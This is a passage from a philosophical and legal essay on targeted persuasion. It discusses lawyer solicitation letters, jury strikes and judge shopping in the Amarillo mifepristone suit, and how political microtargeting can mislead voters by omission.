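But the study contained little about whether the letters led to bad judgment, as distinct from distress. Justice Kennedy, dissenting, complained that the summary included no surveys and few details of how the researchers had chosen their samples. Most of the research it described concerned television and telephone-book advertising, and only two pages summarised a study of what Floridians thought of the letters. When a justice asked what a typical injured person receives in the mail, the Bar's lawyer did not know. McHenry's side offered no figures of its own, and O'Connor found no case in which a prompt letter had saved anyone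 from harm. The 45 per cent figure covers only what recipients thought of lawyers' motives, and nobody showed whether the letters led people to hire worse lawyers or accept worse settlements.

So the ruling rests on distress and on the reputation of lawyers. Reputation is a poor ground for a moral objection on the victim's behalf, since protecting it mainly benefits lawyers. Kennedy thought that suppressing truthful speech to protect it was simply censorship.

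He also argued that the wait would most hurt people who lack schooling, fluency or experience of the law. Educated people who know the legal system can find a lawyer for themselves, but these people depend on a letter. During the 30 days, insurers' adjusters and the other side's investigators are still free to call on them, gather evidence and offer a settlement.

### One list, two reasons

The people on a court's foreclosure docket need a lawyer, but they are also frightened, and many cannot tell a good lawyer from a bad one. Shapero would have copied the same names whether he was looking for people in need or people who were vulnerable. This overlap is common, because whatever makes people need a message, such as illness, ignorance or a lack of time, often also makes it hard for them to judge.

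The two facts bear on different decisions, so they don't simply cancel out. The woman on the list should get the message soon because she needs it, but her vulnerability is a reason to deliver it in a form she can resist, which means in writing, without false urgency, and with a chance to back out. Ohralik responded to Holbert's need and took advantage of her vulnerability. Shapero's letter is much better, although "Call NOW" would be easier to defend if he had told readers what deadline they faced.

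Walter's case is simpler, because unless he lives on an affected street he is vulnerable without needing Nora's letter.

When need and weakness go together, we can judge a lawyer's reasons by whom he leaves out. A landlord with ten mortgaged buildings may need a foreclosure lawyer as much as a pensioner with one small house, but he is harder to frighten. A lawyer who chooses by need writes to both. Another lawyer might search the same docket and write only to old people who live alone. His letter may be identical, and everyone who gets it may need help. But Brennan's argument does not cover him, because he leaves people out for being likely to argue, and Brennan defended leaving out people who had no use for the letter.

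He could reply that isolated old people are the least likely to find a lawyer on their own, as Kennedy said of the victims who would lose most in Florida. That may be true, but if it is his real reason for writing to them, he should be glad for a recipient to show the letter to her daughter or a rival lawyer before she calls him. He is counting on her isolation if he would rather she didn't.

### Waiting periods and labels

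A waiting period separates need from vulnerability only if distress fades faster than the need for help. That may happen after a minor crash. After a serious one, as Kennedy noted, someone often has to find witnesses and preserve evidence immediately. Florida's 30-day wait applies to both, and O'Connor accepted this because she thought it too difficult to distinguish victims by how much they were suffering. A month is also too short for some people. Walter's wife died a month ago, and if an accident had killed her, the Florida rule would stop protecting him at about the time Nora writes.

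Making lawyers wait before they write works badly in foreclosure, because the homeowner's fear lasts as long as the lawsuit and the time left to save the house keeps shrinking. New York's former rule, *N.Y. Comp. Codes R. & Regs. tit. 22 § 1200.7.3*, made an exception to its 30-day wait for cases with a filing due within the 30 days. Texas wrote its 30-day ban less carefully. The ban also covered letters to people who had been arrested or sued, although someone under arrest may need a lawyer that day. Hinshaw's *Federal District Court Strikes Down Texas Criminal Restrictions on Professional Solicitations* reports that a federal court permanently blocked the ban in 2010.

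It is also hard to explain why accident victims should get a waiting period when others do not. In a proposed rule comment reported by JD Supra, the drafters observed that a person who needs a lawyer for a divorce, bankruptcy or criminal charge may be "just as overwhelmed". If vulnerability justified a waiting period, these people would all qualify and all lose time. A waiting period would be easier to defend if it bound insurers as well as lawyers, since the victim would be free of pressure from both sides.

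Under *Ohio R. Prof'l. Cond. 7.3*, a lawyer who wants to write to the defendant in a civil suit must first check the docket to confirm that the defendant has received formal notice of the suit. A defendant should not have to learn of the suit from a lawyer who wants her business. The delay spares her that shock and does her little harm.

A label reading "advertising material" on an envelope lets the reader know that the sender wants something, which partly answers O'Connor's worry about false concern. It does not make a frightened person calmer or better able to compare lawyers, and a labelled letter can still arrive on the day of a funeral. The ABA dropped its labelling requirement in 2018. According to Justia's *ABA Approves Changes to Lawyer Advertising and Other Rules*, the ABA reasoned that people are now used to advertisements and can recognise them without a label. That is probably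 true of a glossy brochure, but less obviously so of a typed letter that names the reader's lender.

The rules that Ohralik broke separated the two in another way. A lawyer could tell an accident victim about her rights without being asked, but generally could not accept paid work as a result. Holbert could then have heard about the insurance clause from someone with nothing to gain from her confusion. But few lawyers would have made the trip without the prospect of a fee, which, as Marshall noted, was Ohralik's reason for telling her.

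### Where the professional rules stand

The ABA's model rules bind lawyers only in states that adopt them, but most states have adopted some version. Gleason (2018) sets out the current model in *Recent amendments to Rules 7.1 — 7.5 of the ABA Model Rules*. The model defines solicitation as an offer of legal services to a specific person whom the lawyer knows, or should know, to need them in a particular matter. It lets lawyers select people by need in this way if they contact them in writing. It forbids most live contact for profit, whether in person, by telephone or by video, with exceptions for other lawyers, people with close or existing ties to the lawyer, and businesses that routinely buy such services. Lawyers may not use coercion, duress or harassment, or solicit anyone who has told them to stop.

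States still disagree about whether lawyers must wait before soliciting clients. Florida has kept its 30-day wait, as ABA Journal's *Out of Bounds* (2026) confirms, and The Florida Bar's *R. Regul. Fl. Bar 4-7.18* extends the ban on in-person solicitation to include video calls. Sawicki (2026), in *NY Rule Rewrite Drops 30-Day Pause For Atty Soliciting*, reported in June that New York's courts had removed the state's wait. The New York State Bar Association's *Understanding Changes to New York State Lawyer Advertising Rules* explains that the new rule focuses on coercive methods.

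Meanwhile, the Supreme Court of California (2026) amended its solicitation rule, effective 1 June. The aim stated in the State Bar of California's *Proposed Amended Rule of Professional Conduct 7.3 (Reissued)* (2025) was to make lawyers wait before soliciting, so that people could first complete safety planning and use the protection of the courts. Keeping people safe is a new purpose for such a delay, and a more definite one than letting grief subside.

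The ABA's model treats text messages like letters because the reader can pause before answering or not answer. A report published by the Colorado Judicial Branch adds that such messages leave a verbatim record. Under the model, Ohralik still could not visit Carol McClintock in hospital to ask for her business, but he could text her there. She would be in the same pain and know as little about insurance, but she could show the message to her parents before replying.

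## Picking the jurors or the judge who will decide

Jurors and judges decide what happens to other people, whereas the homeowners on Shapero's list could decide only whether to hire him. A lawyer who influences which jurors or judge will hear a case may therefore greatly improve the chance of winning it before anyone gives evidence. American law lets both sides of a jury trial influence the choice of jurors within limits, and it has also let some plaintiffs choose their own judge.

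Nora wrote to Ellen because Ellen alone could commit the town's money. If any one of twenty officials could have done so, Nora could have looked for the most obliging one, and she would have been choosing who makes the decision.

### How lawyers remove jurors

American courts summoned more than 37 million people for jury service in 2019 and swore in fewer than 1.3 million, according to figures cited in *The Effect of Jury Selection on Convictions by Race* (Halper and Kashner, 2024). The people who turn up for a trial form the venire, or jury pool. The judge excuses those who cannot serve, for example because of illness or hardship. The judge and lawyers then question the rest, a stage called voir dire.

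Either side may challenge a juror "for cause" by arguing that the person cannot be impartial. The judge rules on each challenge, and according to U.S. Courts' *Facts and Case Summary*, each side may make any number of them. Each side also has a fixed number of peremptory strikes, which remove a juror without a stated reason. The median state allows six per side in a felony trial without a possible death sentence. In some courts the two sides strike names from the same list at the same time, and in others they take turns until twelve people remain.

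Lawyers can strike potential jurors but cannot appoint them. A prosecutor cannot keep a juror she wants if the defence strikes him. Each side strikes the people it fears most, which in theory leaves jurors who don't strongly favour either side. The adversarial system, in which each side argues its case before a neutral decider, allows partisan strikes on the assumption that the two sides' strikes will offset each other.

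Judges can remove biased jurors, but many trial lawyers think they miss too many. The lawyers said so after *Petition to Amend Rules 18.4 and 18.5 of Rules of Criminal Procedure*, filed by two Arizona appeal judges (Swann and McMurdie, 2021), asked the state's highest court to abolish peremptory strikes. One prosecutor complained that a juror can announce strong views about the police and still stay on by saying the "magic words" that he can be fair. A lawyer who sues doctors wrote that years of political speeches about frivolous lawsuits had given jurors attitudes they did not recognise in themselves. Most of the judges in Mohave County also opposed the change and thought it would hurt defendants. They noted that when courts cut the number of strikes during the pandemic, every motion objecting to the cut came from a defendant.

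### Whom a discriminatory strike wrongs

At James Batson's burglary trial in Kentucky, the prosecutor used four of six strikes to remove all four Black people in the pool. An all-white jury convicted Batson, who was Black. In *Batson v. Kentucky* (1986), the U.S. Supreme Court held, seven to two, that a prosecutor may not strike jurors because of their race, or on the assumption that Black jurors will favour a Black defendant.

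The Court thought that striking jurors because of their race harms the accused, who loses the protection of a jury chosen without discrimination. Such strikes also harm the excluded juror, whose race has nothing to do with his fitness to serve, and the whole community, which loses confidence in the courts.

A defendant who objects must first point to facts that suggest discrimination. The prosecutor must then give a neutral explanation, and the judge decides whether to believe it. Justice Marshall joined the majority but predicted that this would not work, because anyone can think of a neutral explanation. One prosecutor had justified a strike by saying that the juror "never cracked a smile". Marshall wanted to abolish peremptory strikes. The later record mostly supports his prediction. McMurdie, Carroll and colleagues (2025) report in *Arizona's Elimination of Peremptory Challenges* that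 by 2010 more than 100 defendants in Tennessee had raised *Batson* claims and none had won a reversal.

The U.S. Supreme Court's *J.E.B. v. Alabama ex rel. T.B.* (1994) extended the rule to sex. Alabama had sued to establish that a man was a child's father, and used nine of its ten strikes to remove men from the jury. It argued that men might sympathise with him and women with the mother. The Court refused to accept a stereotype as a justification, even one with some statistical support, and again said that such strikes harm the litigants, the community and the excluded jurors.

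The jurors who remain hear ordinary argument from both sides and may have no complaint. The defendant and the juror whom the prosecutor sent home do have one, but Mitchell and Douglas's five features cover neither of them. That juror is like Rebecca, the waitress from whom Galley's professor withheld his evidence, except that the prosecutor has judged a whole race or sex unfit to weigh the case and acts with the State's authority.

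### When both sides do it

The father in *J.E.B.* had used all but one of his own strikes against women. Justice Scalia argued in dissent that no group was treated unequally, because lawyers strike every group in one kind of case or another, and it is hard to say which group suffers from the practice as a whole. Trial lawyers defend skewing a jury in a similar way, pointing out that their opponents have the same opportunity.

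The majority replied that the right to fair selection belongs to jurors as well as litigants. If the father strikes a woman because of her sex, she is no better off if the State has also struck a man because of his. Scalia warned that this reasoning would also bar a prosecutor from choosing a female officer to testify on the ground that a mostly female jury might find her more convincing. But that choice would tailor the case to the jury without excluding anyone from it.

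Even for the litigants, equal numbers of strikes can have very unequal effects, because giving strikes to both sides protects a large group much better than a small one. After the challenges for cause in *J.E.B.*, 10 men and 23 women remained. The State removed nine of the men and the father used his last strike on the tenth, leaving an all-female jury. The father could have used every strike on women without coming close to an all-male jury. Batson's lawyer had nine strikes and the prosecutor had six, but the prosecutor needed only four to remove every Black person, while nine were far too few to remove the white majority.

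Justice O'Connor agreed with the result in *J.E.B.* but wanted the limit on striking jurors by sex to apply only to the government. She thought a battered wife on trial for wounding her husband should be free to seek as many female jurors as possible. Scalia answered that if only defendants could strike by sex, men accused of rape would face juries without women. His answer is a good one, and it also shows why the public has an interest in the jury that neither party can be relied on to protect.

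Arizona's Supreme Court abolished peremptory strikes from January 2022, the first state court to do so. England and Wales had abolished them in 1988, and Canada in 2019. In *The End of Batson?*, Frampton and Osowski (2024) found that one reason a very conservative court took such a radical step was that many of the people involved considered other states' reforms, which addressed implicit bias, "too woke".

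McMurdie and colleagues measured how much the non-white share shrank between the jury pool and the final jury in Maricopa County, where most Arizonans live, in 2019 and 2022. The loss was about a third smaller in 2022 in criminal cases and a sixth smaller in civil ones, although the loss of Hispanic jurors in civil cases grew. Critics had feared biased holdouts, but there was no sign of them in the rate of deadlocked juries, which stayed below 7 per cent of criminal trials in both years. McMurdie had co-written the petition to abolish peremptory strikes, and the pandemic between the two years weakens the comparison.

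Halper and Kashner had a better design. They compared verdicts on Hispanic defendants, identified by surname, with verdicts on other defendants before and after the change, and used New Mexico, which kept its strikes, as a control. The gap in conviction rates moved by about 13 percentage points in favour of Hispanic defendants, with a margin of error from roughly 4 to 23 points. They found no such shift in trials that a judge decided without a jury. Earlier research had suggested that the two sides' strikes largely cancel out in their effect on a jury's racial make-up, but if Halper and Kashner are right, the strikes still had a net effect on verdicts.

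Their estimate may be too large. It implies that Hispanic defendants were about 8 points more likely than others to be convicted before the change and about 6 points less likely after it. Ending an unfair practice would normally close a gap without reversing it. Perhaps the Hispanic defendants who went to trial had stronger cases all along, and biased juries had hidden this. Halper and Kashner had no data on the jurors, so they could not check.

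Even when both sides can strike the same number of jurors, the side that knows more about them has an advantage. In a trial reported in EIN Presswire's *AI Use in Florida Jury Selection Sparks Debate Over Fairness* (2026), two defence lawyers gave ChatGPT and Claude their notes on each potential juror's job, education, pets and views on free speech. The software wrote profiles, suggested questions and updated the odds of winning as the lawyers considered different juries. It estimated a 57 per cent chance of winning with the final jury, which acquitted their client, a fire chief accused of stalking a neighbour, in about half an hour. One acquittal is almost no evidence of whether the odds were right. *Predicting Juror Predisposition Using Machine Learning* (2026) notes that few studies have rigorously tested whether even human jury consultants do better than chance.

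If such tools do work, a poor defendant with six strikes and no software will be at a disadvantage against a prosecutor who has both. The tools could also hide discrimination from the lawyers who rely on them. In July 2025 the American Bar Association advised that lawyers may not make unlawful strikes on the advice of a client, a consultant or AI software, as ABA Journal's *ABA ethics opinion addresses jury selection discrimination from consultants and AI technology* reports. According to a law firm's Law Firm Defense Blog, a lawyer must find out in general terms how a program ranks jurors. But Bloomberg Law's *ABA Says Unlawful Jury Selection Bias Not 'Legitimate Advocacy'* (2025) reports that courts have allowed strikes based on age or marital status, so a program that rejects everyone under thirty may be lawful.

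### The suit filed in Amarillo

Most of the 94 federal district courts assign judges at random. But some send a case to a judge in the division where the plaintiff files it, and a few divisions have only one judge. U.S. Courts' *Conference Acts to Promote Random Case Assignment* (2024) acknowledges that a plaintiff can pick the judge by filing in one of those divisions, which lawyers call judge shopping.

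In November 2022 the Alliance for Hippocratic Medicine, a group of anti-abortion medical organisations, sued the Food and Drug Administration in Amarillo, Texas. It wanted the court to undo the agency's 2000 approval of the abortion drug mifepristone. The Alliance had incorporated in Amarillo three months before. Almost every civil case filed there went to Judge Matthew Kacsmaryk, who had worked for a conservative Christian legal organisation before he joined the bench. In April 2023 he suspended the approval nationwide.

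The Supreme Court paused Kacsmaryk's order two weeks later, so the drug stayed on sale. In June 2024 it ruled unanimously that the plaintiffs had no right to sue, because the FDA's decisions had not injured them. The justices did not say whether he had misjudged the medical evidence. But any judge should have dismissed the case at the outset, and it had come close to taking a drug away from patients in every state.

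The Alliance argued its case openly. The FDA's lawyers answered in court, and anyone could read the main filings. Nobody deceived Kacsmaryk, pressured him or exploited a weakness in his thinking, and he had every right to hear the case. If the plaintiffs did something wrong, they wronged the FDA and the patients who used the drug. The FDA could not strike a judge the way a defendant can strike a juror. It could ask for a transfer or a recusal, but Kacsmaryk himself would be the first to rule on either request.

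In March 2024 the Judicial Conference, which makes policy for the federal courts, called for cases to be assigned randomly across a whole district when a plaintiff asks a court to block or compel a government policy statewide or nationwide. Its committee reasoned that having a local judge matters less when the ruling will reach far beyond the local community. But three days later, Van Tatenhove (2024), in *Guidance for Civil Case Assignment in the District Courts*, told judges that the policy did not impair their discretion. Some critics had said the policy conflicted with a federal statute on assigning cases, according to ABA Journal's *U.S. courts clarify policy limiting 'judge shopping'*. The quotation marks in the title of Anderson and Gugliuzza (2024), *The Judicial Conference and Its Random Assignment "Policy"*, suggest that the two law professors doubted it was really a policy. The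 Northern District of Texas, which includes Amarillo, decided that spring to keep its existing system.

Van Tatenhove's committee also expected that a plaintiff might evade random assignment by filing a modest local claim, drawing the judge he wants, and only then asking for a nationwide order. The guidance suggests that if he asks for that order within thirty days, the judge should send the case back for random assignment.

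### The odds of finding one who agrees

Suppose a bad argument has a 10 per cent chance of convincing any given judge, and each judge reacts independently. The argument then succeeds 10 per cent of the time before one randomly chosen judge.

It must convince at least two members of a three-person panel that decides by majority. The chance that it convinces exactly two is 3 × 0.1² × 0.9, or 0.027, and the chance that it convinces all three is 0.1³, or 0.001, so its chance of winning a majority is 2.8 per cent.

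Suppose a persuader has an argument that nine judges in ten would reject, but he may approach twenty judges, any one of whom can grant his request alone. The probability that all twenty refuse is 0.9²⁰, or about 0.12, so he succeeds about 88 per cent of the time. Seven judges are enough to give him a better than even chance.

Real judges are not independent in this way. They may have read the same precedents and react alike, so a second judge adds no further chance of agreement. Or they may differ in ways everyone can predict, so two of the twenty would always accept the argument and the rest never would. In both cases, a judge picked at random still has a one in ten chance of agreeing.

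| Who decides | Judges react independently | All twenty react alike | Two always agree, eighteen never do |
|---|---|---|---|
| One random judge | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| Majority of three random judges | 2.8% | 10% | 1.6% |
| Any one of twenty, all approached | 88% | 10% | 100% |
| One judge the plaintiff picks | 10% | 10% | 100% |

The 88 per cent figure therefore depends heavily on independence. If judges tend to make the same mistakes, approaching more of them helps less. But the last column is probably closest to the situation in Amarillo. A plaintiff who can predict which judge will agree needs only one attempt. If nobody could predict a judge's reaction, choosing a judge would achieve nothing, and plaintiffs would hardly bother.

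Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg described a related problem in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (2016). In their example, several scientists have each made the same dangerous discovery and must decide whether to publish. All of them mean well, and each estimates the benefits and harms with some error. If any one of them can publish alone, the most optimistic estimate determines the outcome, so publication happens more often than it should, and the problem gets worse as the number of scientists grows. The example doesn't involve persuasion, but a persuader who goes from judge to judge deliberately exploits the same effect.

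Their remedy is for each person to give weight to what the others would decide, for example by talking to them, deferring to a majority, or treating being alone in her view as a sign that she has made a mistake. An official Nora approaches could ask how many of her colleagues have already said no. A judge who learns that a plaintiff went out of his way to get his case before her might ask why, although she still has to rule on it. Random assignment helps her because it stops the plaintiff from choosing his judge. A panel helps because one unusual member cannot decide the case alone. Similarly, a candidate who wins over one unusual voter gains only one vote.

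Federal courts came closest to the twenty-judge example when different plaintiffs challenged the same policy in different districts. One win was enough to block the policy, so the government had to win every case to keep it in force. In *Trump v. CASA* (2025), the Supreme Court made such blocks harder to get by holding that judges probably lack the power to issue injunctions that protect people outside the case. The Court did not restrict class actions or decide whether judges may still set aside a federal agency's action for everyone, which is close to what the Alliance had asked Kacsmaryk to do.

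### Taking turns with friendly judges

Defenders of judge shopping can also say that both sides do it, and that each gets its turn over the years. Conservative groups took their complaints about Democratic presidents to courts in Texas, and liberal groups have taken theirs about Republican presidents to courts they expected to be friendlier, though usually ones with several judges.

This defence is weaker than the one Scalia made of jury strikes. A prosecutor and a defendant strike jurors from the same jury, so each can undo some of what the other has done. Two political camps that pick judges in different lawsuits do not offset each other in this way. Each gets a sympathetic hearing for its own case, and the weak arguments of both succeed too often. A patient who loses access to a drug under one president is not compensated when a different judge blocks a different policy under the next.

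An individual lawyer has a better excuse. Her client is entitled to the most favourable court the rules allow, and will be at a disadvantage if she files elsewhere on principle while her opponents keep choosing favourable courts. That makes her choice easier to forgive, and puts most of the responsibility on the courts that keep single-judge divisions open to such cases. The hearing is still unfair to the other side, though, and the Alliance's lawyers would presumably have objected if the FDA had been free to choose the judge.

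## A candidate who gives each voter only the arguments that will work

A candidate can choose what each part of the electorate hears, though he cannot choose a friendly electorate the way the Alliance chose a friendly judge. John F. Kennedy's campaign did this in the last days of the 1960 presidential race. According to the *Vanderbilt Historical Review* (2016), Atlanta police had arrested Martin Luther King Jr. and 52 other people after King refused to leave a department store restaurant. The authorities released the others but moved King to a maximum-security prison, and people feared for his safety. Kennedy's opponent, Richard Nixon, did nothing. Kennedy telephoned King's wife, Coretta, to express his concern. His brother Robert telephoned the judge, and King was soon free.

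The campaign told this story in a pamphlet on blue paper, *The Case of Martin Luther King*, which contrasted "No Comment Nixon" with "a candidate with heart". The campaign printed 500,000 copies, according to *Unfinished Business*, an episode of a JFK Library podcast about the election, and workers gave them mainly to Black voters, many of them at church. The pamphlet included a statement by King's father, a Baptist minister. Wofford (2003), who worked on civil rights for the campaign, recalls that the elder King had signed a newspaper advertisement for Nixon solely because Kennedy was a Catholic. After the call, the elder King promised Kennedy all his votes.

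Meanwhile George Smathers, a Florida politician who opposed civil rights, was running Kennedy's campaign in the South. He presented Kennedy to white voters, most of whom apparently supported segregation, as the Northerner they could trust. Robert Kennedy worried about how these voters would react to the King affair.

The pamphlet itself is hard to object to. It described something Kennedy had done that its readers had good reason to care about, and sending it to everyone would have invited segregationists to punish him. But its readers would also have wanted to know what Smathers was saying.

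### Three rallies

In 1995 the philosopher Claudia Mills described a less admirable politician. In a blue-collar neighbourhood hit by recession, he talks about jobs and doesn't tell the conservative voters there that he supports gay rights. He tells a gay and lesbian lobbying group that he does, but leaves out his plan to cut government spending on AIDS research. He announces the cuts to a group called Citizens Against the Deficit.

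Mills thinks this is acceptable. No speech can cover every policy, so a politician may reasonably concentrate on what his audience considers most important. Mitchell and Douglas accept that principle but deny that the politician is following it. The lobbying group may care as much about medical research as about gay rights, and he avoids discussing medical research there because it would lose him votes.

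One test is whether the candidate would have stayed silent if he held the opposite position. If he planned to spend more on AIDS research, he would surely tell the lobbying group, so a lack of time does not explain his silence about the cuts. His silence in the blue-collar neighbourhood is easier to defend. People who have just lost their jobs may want to hear about little else, so he might have skipped gay rights there whatever his view.

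### Peter's honest campaign

Mitchell (2024), in *A Too Intimate Internet*, imagines a more scrupulous candidate, Peter, who has resolved to win by rational persuasion alone. He tells no lies, makes no false promises, and has well-reasoned, evidence-based arguments for all his policies. He knows that any argument will fail with some voters, because they have reasonable objections to it, are biased against it, or cannot follow it. So he gathers data on the electorate and shows each voter only the arguments likely to convince her. He sends nothing to voters whom no argument would convince, since that would waste money and prompt them to prepare objections.

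Mitchell thinks Peter misleads people, and uses the work of Paul Grice, a philosopher of language, to explain how. In a 1975 essay, Grice described conversation as a cooperative activity whose participants share some purpose, however vague. Under his cooperative principle, each participant should contribute what that purpose requires at that point in the conversation. He divided the principle into more specific maxims, such as being relevant and having evidence for what one asserts. The first maxim of quantity is "Make your contribution as informative as is required".

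Suppose a driver asks the way to the station. A passer-by truthfully tells him it is at the end of the next road, but doesn't mention that the road is one-way, so cars cannot reach the station along it. The driver assumes she would have mentioned any obstacle, so she has misled him.

People often depart from Grice's maxims harmlessly. A speaker can opt out of a maxim by making clear that she is not following it, or flout it so blatantly that everyone understands, as in irony. Sometimes two maxims clash and she has to choose between them. Grice reserved the word "violate" for covert failures, in which the listener goes on believing that the speaker is following the maxim. Mitchell argues that Peter does this:

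1. A voter who sees Peter's messages assumes, unless he signals otherwise, that they are as informative as their purpose requires.
2. Their purpose is to give her reasons to vote for him.
3. Peter withholds some of what he considers important reasons, because he expects them not to work on her.
4. He gives no sign of this, so he violates the maxim of quantity.
5. She therefore believes that she has seen more or less his whole case, and that he doesn't much care about the issues he hasn't mentioned.
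6. These beliefs are false, so she votes with a mistaken idea of what he stands for.

Breaking one of Grice's maxims is not morally wrong in itself. Mitchell's moral objection is that Peter misleads voters about what kind of candidate he is by presenting himself differently to different groups. Mitchell thinks voters in a democracy should be able to judge a candidate on all his merits and flaws.

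One objection is that Grice also told speakers to be brief, and Peter cannot fit his whole programme into one advertisement, so perhaps this is only a clash between maxims. Mitchell replies that an online campaign shows each voter many advertisements, posts and articles. Peter could send her the same number and cover more of his policies.

Repetition is useful because inattentive people may need to see an argument several times before they take it in. But if Peter is going to show someone twenty advertisements about the same policy, he would lose little by using one of them for another policy. Breakey (2023) makes a similar distinction in *Is Rational Manipulation Permissible?*. A persuader who is short of time may keep to what she thinks are the strongest points, but she doesn't have that excuse in a long discussion or a series of messages. The excuse is still good for a single leaflet,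 so anyone who objects to the Kennedy pamphlet has to look at what else the campaign told the same readers.

### Using voters

Mitchell and Douglas add that a politician who hides relevant policies from his audiences arguably disrespects them, because he treats them as tools for getting elected. Stated this briefly, the charge is too broad, because every candidate who asks for a vote hopes to use it to win.

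Jongepier and Wieland try to make it more precise in a chapter of Jongepier and Klenk's *The Philosophy of Online Manipulation* (2022). They start from Pauline Kleingeld's reading of Kant, on which one person uses another merely as a means if he does not make his use of her conditional on her genuine consent. He may therefore wrong her even if she happens to consent. Jongepier and Wieland imagine a company called Oxbridge Analytica that profiles people's moral principles to get a fascist elected. A user named Frank thinks it over and sincerely approves. The company would have gone ahead whatever he thought, so it uses him merely as a means, as it does everyone else.

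Jongepier and Wieland think the consent that matters most in an election is the voter's consent to giving the party her vote. A party that cares about this consent will want her vote to be her own political choice, and will not keep her uninformed, pressure her or trick her. They argue that parties that microtarget voters usually trick them, often without lying.

*Online Political Microtargeting* (Zuiderveen Borgesius, Möller, Kruikemeier and colleagues, 2018) warns that a party could present itself to each voter as a different one-issue party. In its example, a politician tells unemployed people that he will raise their monthly welfare payments, and tells people who want lower taxes that he will limit welfare to one year. He can sincerely make both promises and even keep them, but an unemployed voter who sees only the first may vote for him without knowing that he plans to end her payments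 after a year.

Peter asks for votes openly and gives real reasons, so only the false impression he leaves resembles a trick. If Mitchell is wrong about that impression, Jongepier and Wieland have little reason to criticize Peter. If Mitchell is right, their account explains why Peter acts badly even when his advertisements change no votes. Their account also suggests a way to judge the politician who promises higher welfare payments. He has at worst been careless if he would be content for the unemployed voter to learn about the one-year limit before election day. But if he hopes she finds out afterwards, he wants her vote whether or not she would choose to give it knowing about the limit.

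Jongepier and Wieland acknowledge that a party could use microtargeting acceptably, for example to encourage people to vote, whoever they vote for. But they doubt that parties will limit themselves to such uses, and say that a ban does not seem excessive.

### What voters expect from an advertisement

The second step in Mitchell's argument is the weakest. If Peter's messages are meant only to give a voter reasons to vote for him, leaving out a policy she would hate makes them no less informative for that purpose. The omission matters because she also needs to know the reasons against him in order to decide how to vote. Mitchell would do better to say that the messages are meant to help her decide, although few people think that is the purpose of campaign advertisements.

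Breakey defends a stricter view of when leaving something out is manipulative. In Breakey's main example, Anna argues with Bob for abortion rights and keeps quiet about some facts about fetal development because she thinks they would lead him to the wrong conclusion. On this view, Anna manipulates Bob only if he has no compelling reason to expect such omissions. People expect them from politicians and salespeople, whose job is to argue for one side. A listener who knows she is getting one side can look for the other. If voters think of Peter this way, they don't believe they have seen his whole case, and the fifth step fails.

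That is a convincing reply to the claim that voters expect completeness, but they may still expect what they see to be a fair sample of what the candidate is telling everybody. Someone who watches a television advertisement knows that it leaves out the candidate's weak points. She can still infer that he is campaigning on the issues he mentions, because her neighbours are watching the same advertisement. This inference fails with Peter's advertisements, and knowing that politicians are one-sided does not help her correct it, because she cannot tell what he has shown other voters. The unemployed voter may be as cynical about politicians as anyone and still have no reason to suspect that the larger payments will stop after twelve months, which puts her in the same position as the driver on his way to the station.

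Other omissions mislead much less. If Peter tells one voter that a new tram line will shorten her journey to work and another that it will clean the air, both know what he intends to build. An omission is serious when he hides something the voter would count against him. Groen-Reijman similarly concludes in *Microtargeting's normative implications* that political microtargeting is sometimes manipulative, but not necessarily so.

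Voters could also stop expecting a fair sample. If everyone assumed that campaigns choose each advertisement for the person who sees it, Peter would no longer mislead anyone by doing so. But voters would then infer almost nothing from a candidate's silence, and an honest candidate with only one priority would find it harder to convince them that he had no others.

### A notice saying "selected for you"

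Peter could try to opt out of the maxim of quantity by adding a notice to each advertisement. Mitchell distinguishes a candidate who merely seems open from one who voters believe is hiding something. In the second case, voters can take the concealment into account. So on Mitchell's view, an honest notice should remove much of the wrong.

A notice saying "Selected for you" would not be honest enough, because online shops use phrases like this to recommend things, and a voter could easily think Peter had picked out the policies that affect her most. A better notice would tell her that he has left out policies he expects her to dislike, and link to them. Jongepier and Wieland predict that a warning on advertisements that target people's personalities would probably make the targeting fail. The notice is less of a risk for Peter, because a sound argument for a tram line is still sound when a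 voter knows why she received it. If the notice would stop the politician with the welfare policy from persuading people, that would be good evidence that he was relying on what they did not know.

Breakey gives an example of a declaration that does work. Courts tell jurors that certain kinds of evidence, such as a defendant's past misconduct, may be kept from them, so a lawyer who stays silent about it does not manipulate them. But the court sets those rules for everyone to help the jury reach a correct verdict, whereas Peter chooses his own omissions and wants to win. A notice from him warns the voter but leaves her to find out what is missing, so the link matters more than the wording. The link also has to be easy to find, because Breakey counts a point buried in the fine print as suppressed.

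### Campaigns with only one cause

Mitchell thinks his argument applies equally to companies, charities and anyone else who tries to persuade a population. It applies less well to a group with a single aim, such as Nora's lead-pipe fund. If she wrote to parents about their children's health and to taxpayers about the cost of putting off repairs, both groups would know what they were supporting, and she has no second policy to hide.

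She could still mislead voters by withholding an argument that contains something they would count against the plan. Suppose she writes to landlords that new pipes will make their buildings more valuable, and tells tenants only that the water will be safe. A tenant who had seen the landlords' letter might have asked what would happen to her rent.

All four people who received Nora's actual letter read her whole case, so Mitchell's argument gives no reason to object to her writing to any of them, including Walter. Mitchell presents it as an objection to precise audience selection, but it applies only to persuaders who have several points to make and don't make all of them to everyone. It therefore can't explain what is wrong with writing to a grieving man because he cannot refuse, since he has seen the whole case.

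### How voters react to promises made to others

Hiding what a candidate says to other people would matter less if voters did not care about it. In *When Pandering is Not Persuasive*, Hersh and Schaffner (2011) describe an experiment on this with 2,500 Americans in October 2010. Each participant read about a fictional candidate for Congress named Williams. Hersh and Schaffner randomly varied whether he was a Democrat or a Republican and whether he vowed to "work hard on behalf of" the middle class, Latinos, unions or religious conservatives. Participants then rated how likely they would be to vote for him, from 0 to 100.

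Williams scored near 50 when he promised to work for the middle class and around 30 when he named Latinos or unions, regardless of his party. When he promised to work for religious conservatives, he scored 40.5 as a Republican and 23.4 as a Democrat. People outside a group tended to rate him lower for appealing to it, and its members mostly liked him no better than when he appealed to the middle class. Born-again Christians, however, did prefer a Republican who promised to work for religious conservatives.

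*Targeted Campaign Appeals and the Value of Ambiguity* (Hersh and Schaffner, 2013) reports several such experiments. Hersh and Schaffner found that voters rarely prefer a targeted appeal to a general one, and that "mistargeted" voters, who see an appeal aimed at someone else, penalise the candidate enough to wipe out his gains.

The 2010 data are much better evidence about people outside a targeted group than about its members. Latinos and union members each made up about 7 per cent of the sample, or roughly 175 people per group. Hersh and Schaffner divided them among eight versions of the description and discarded the roughly one-third of all respondents who answered "not sure". That leaves about 15 Latinos per version, too few to detect a modest preference for the appeal.

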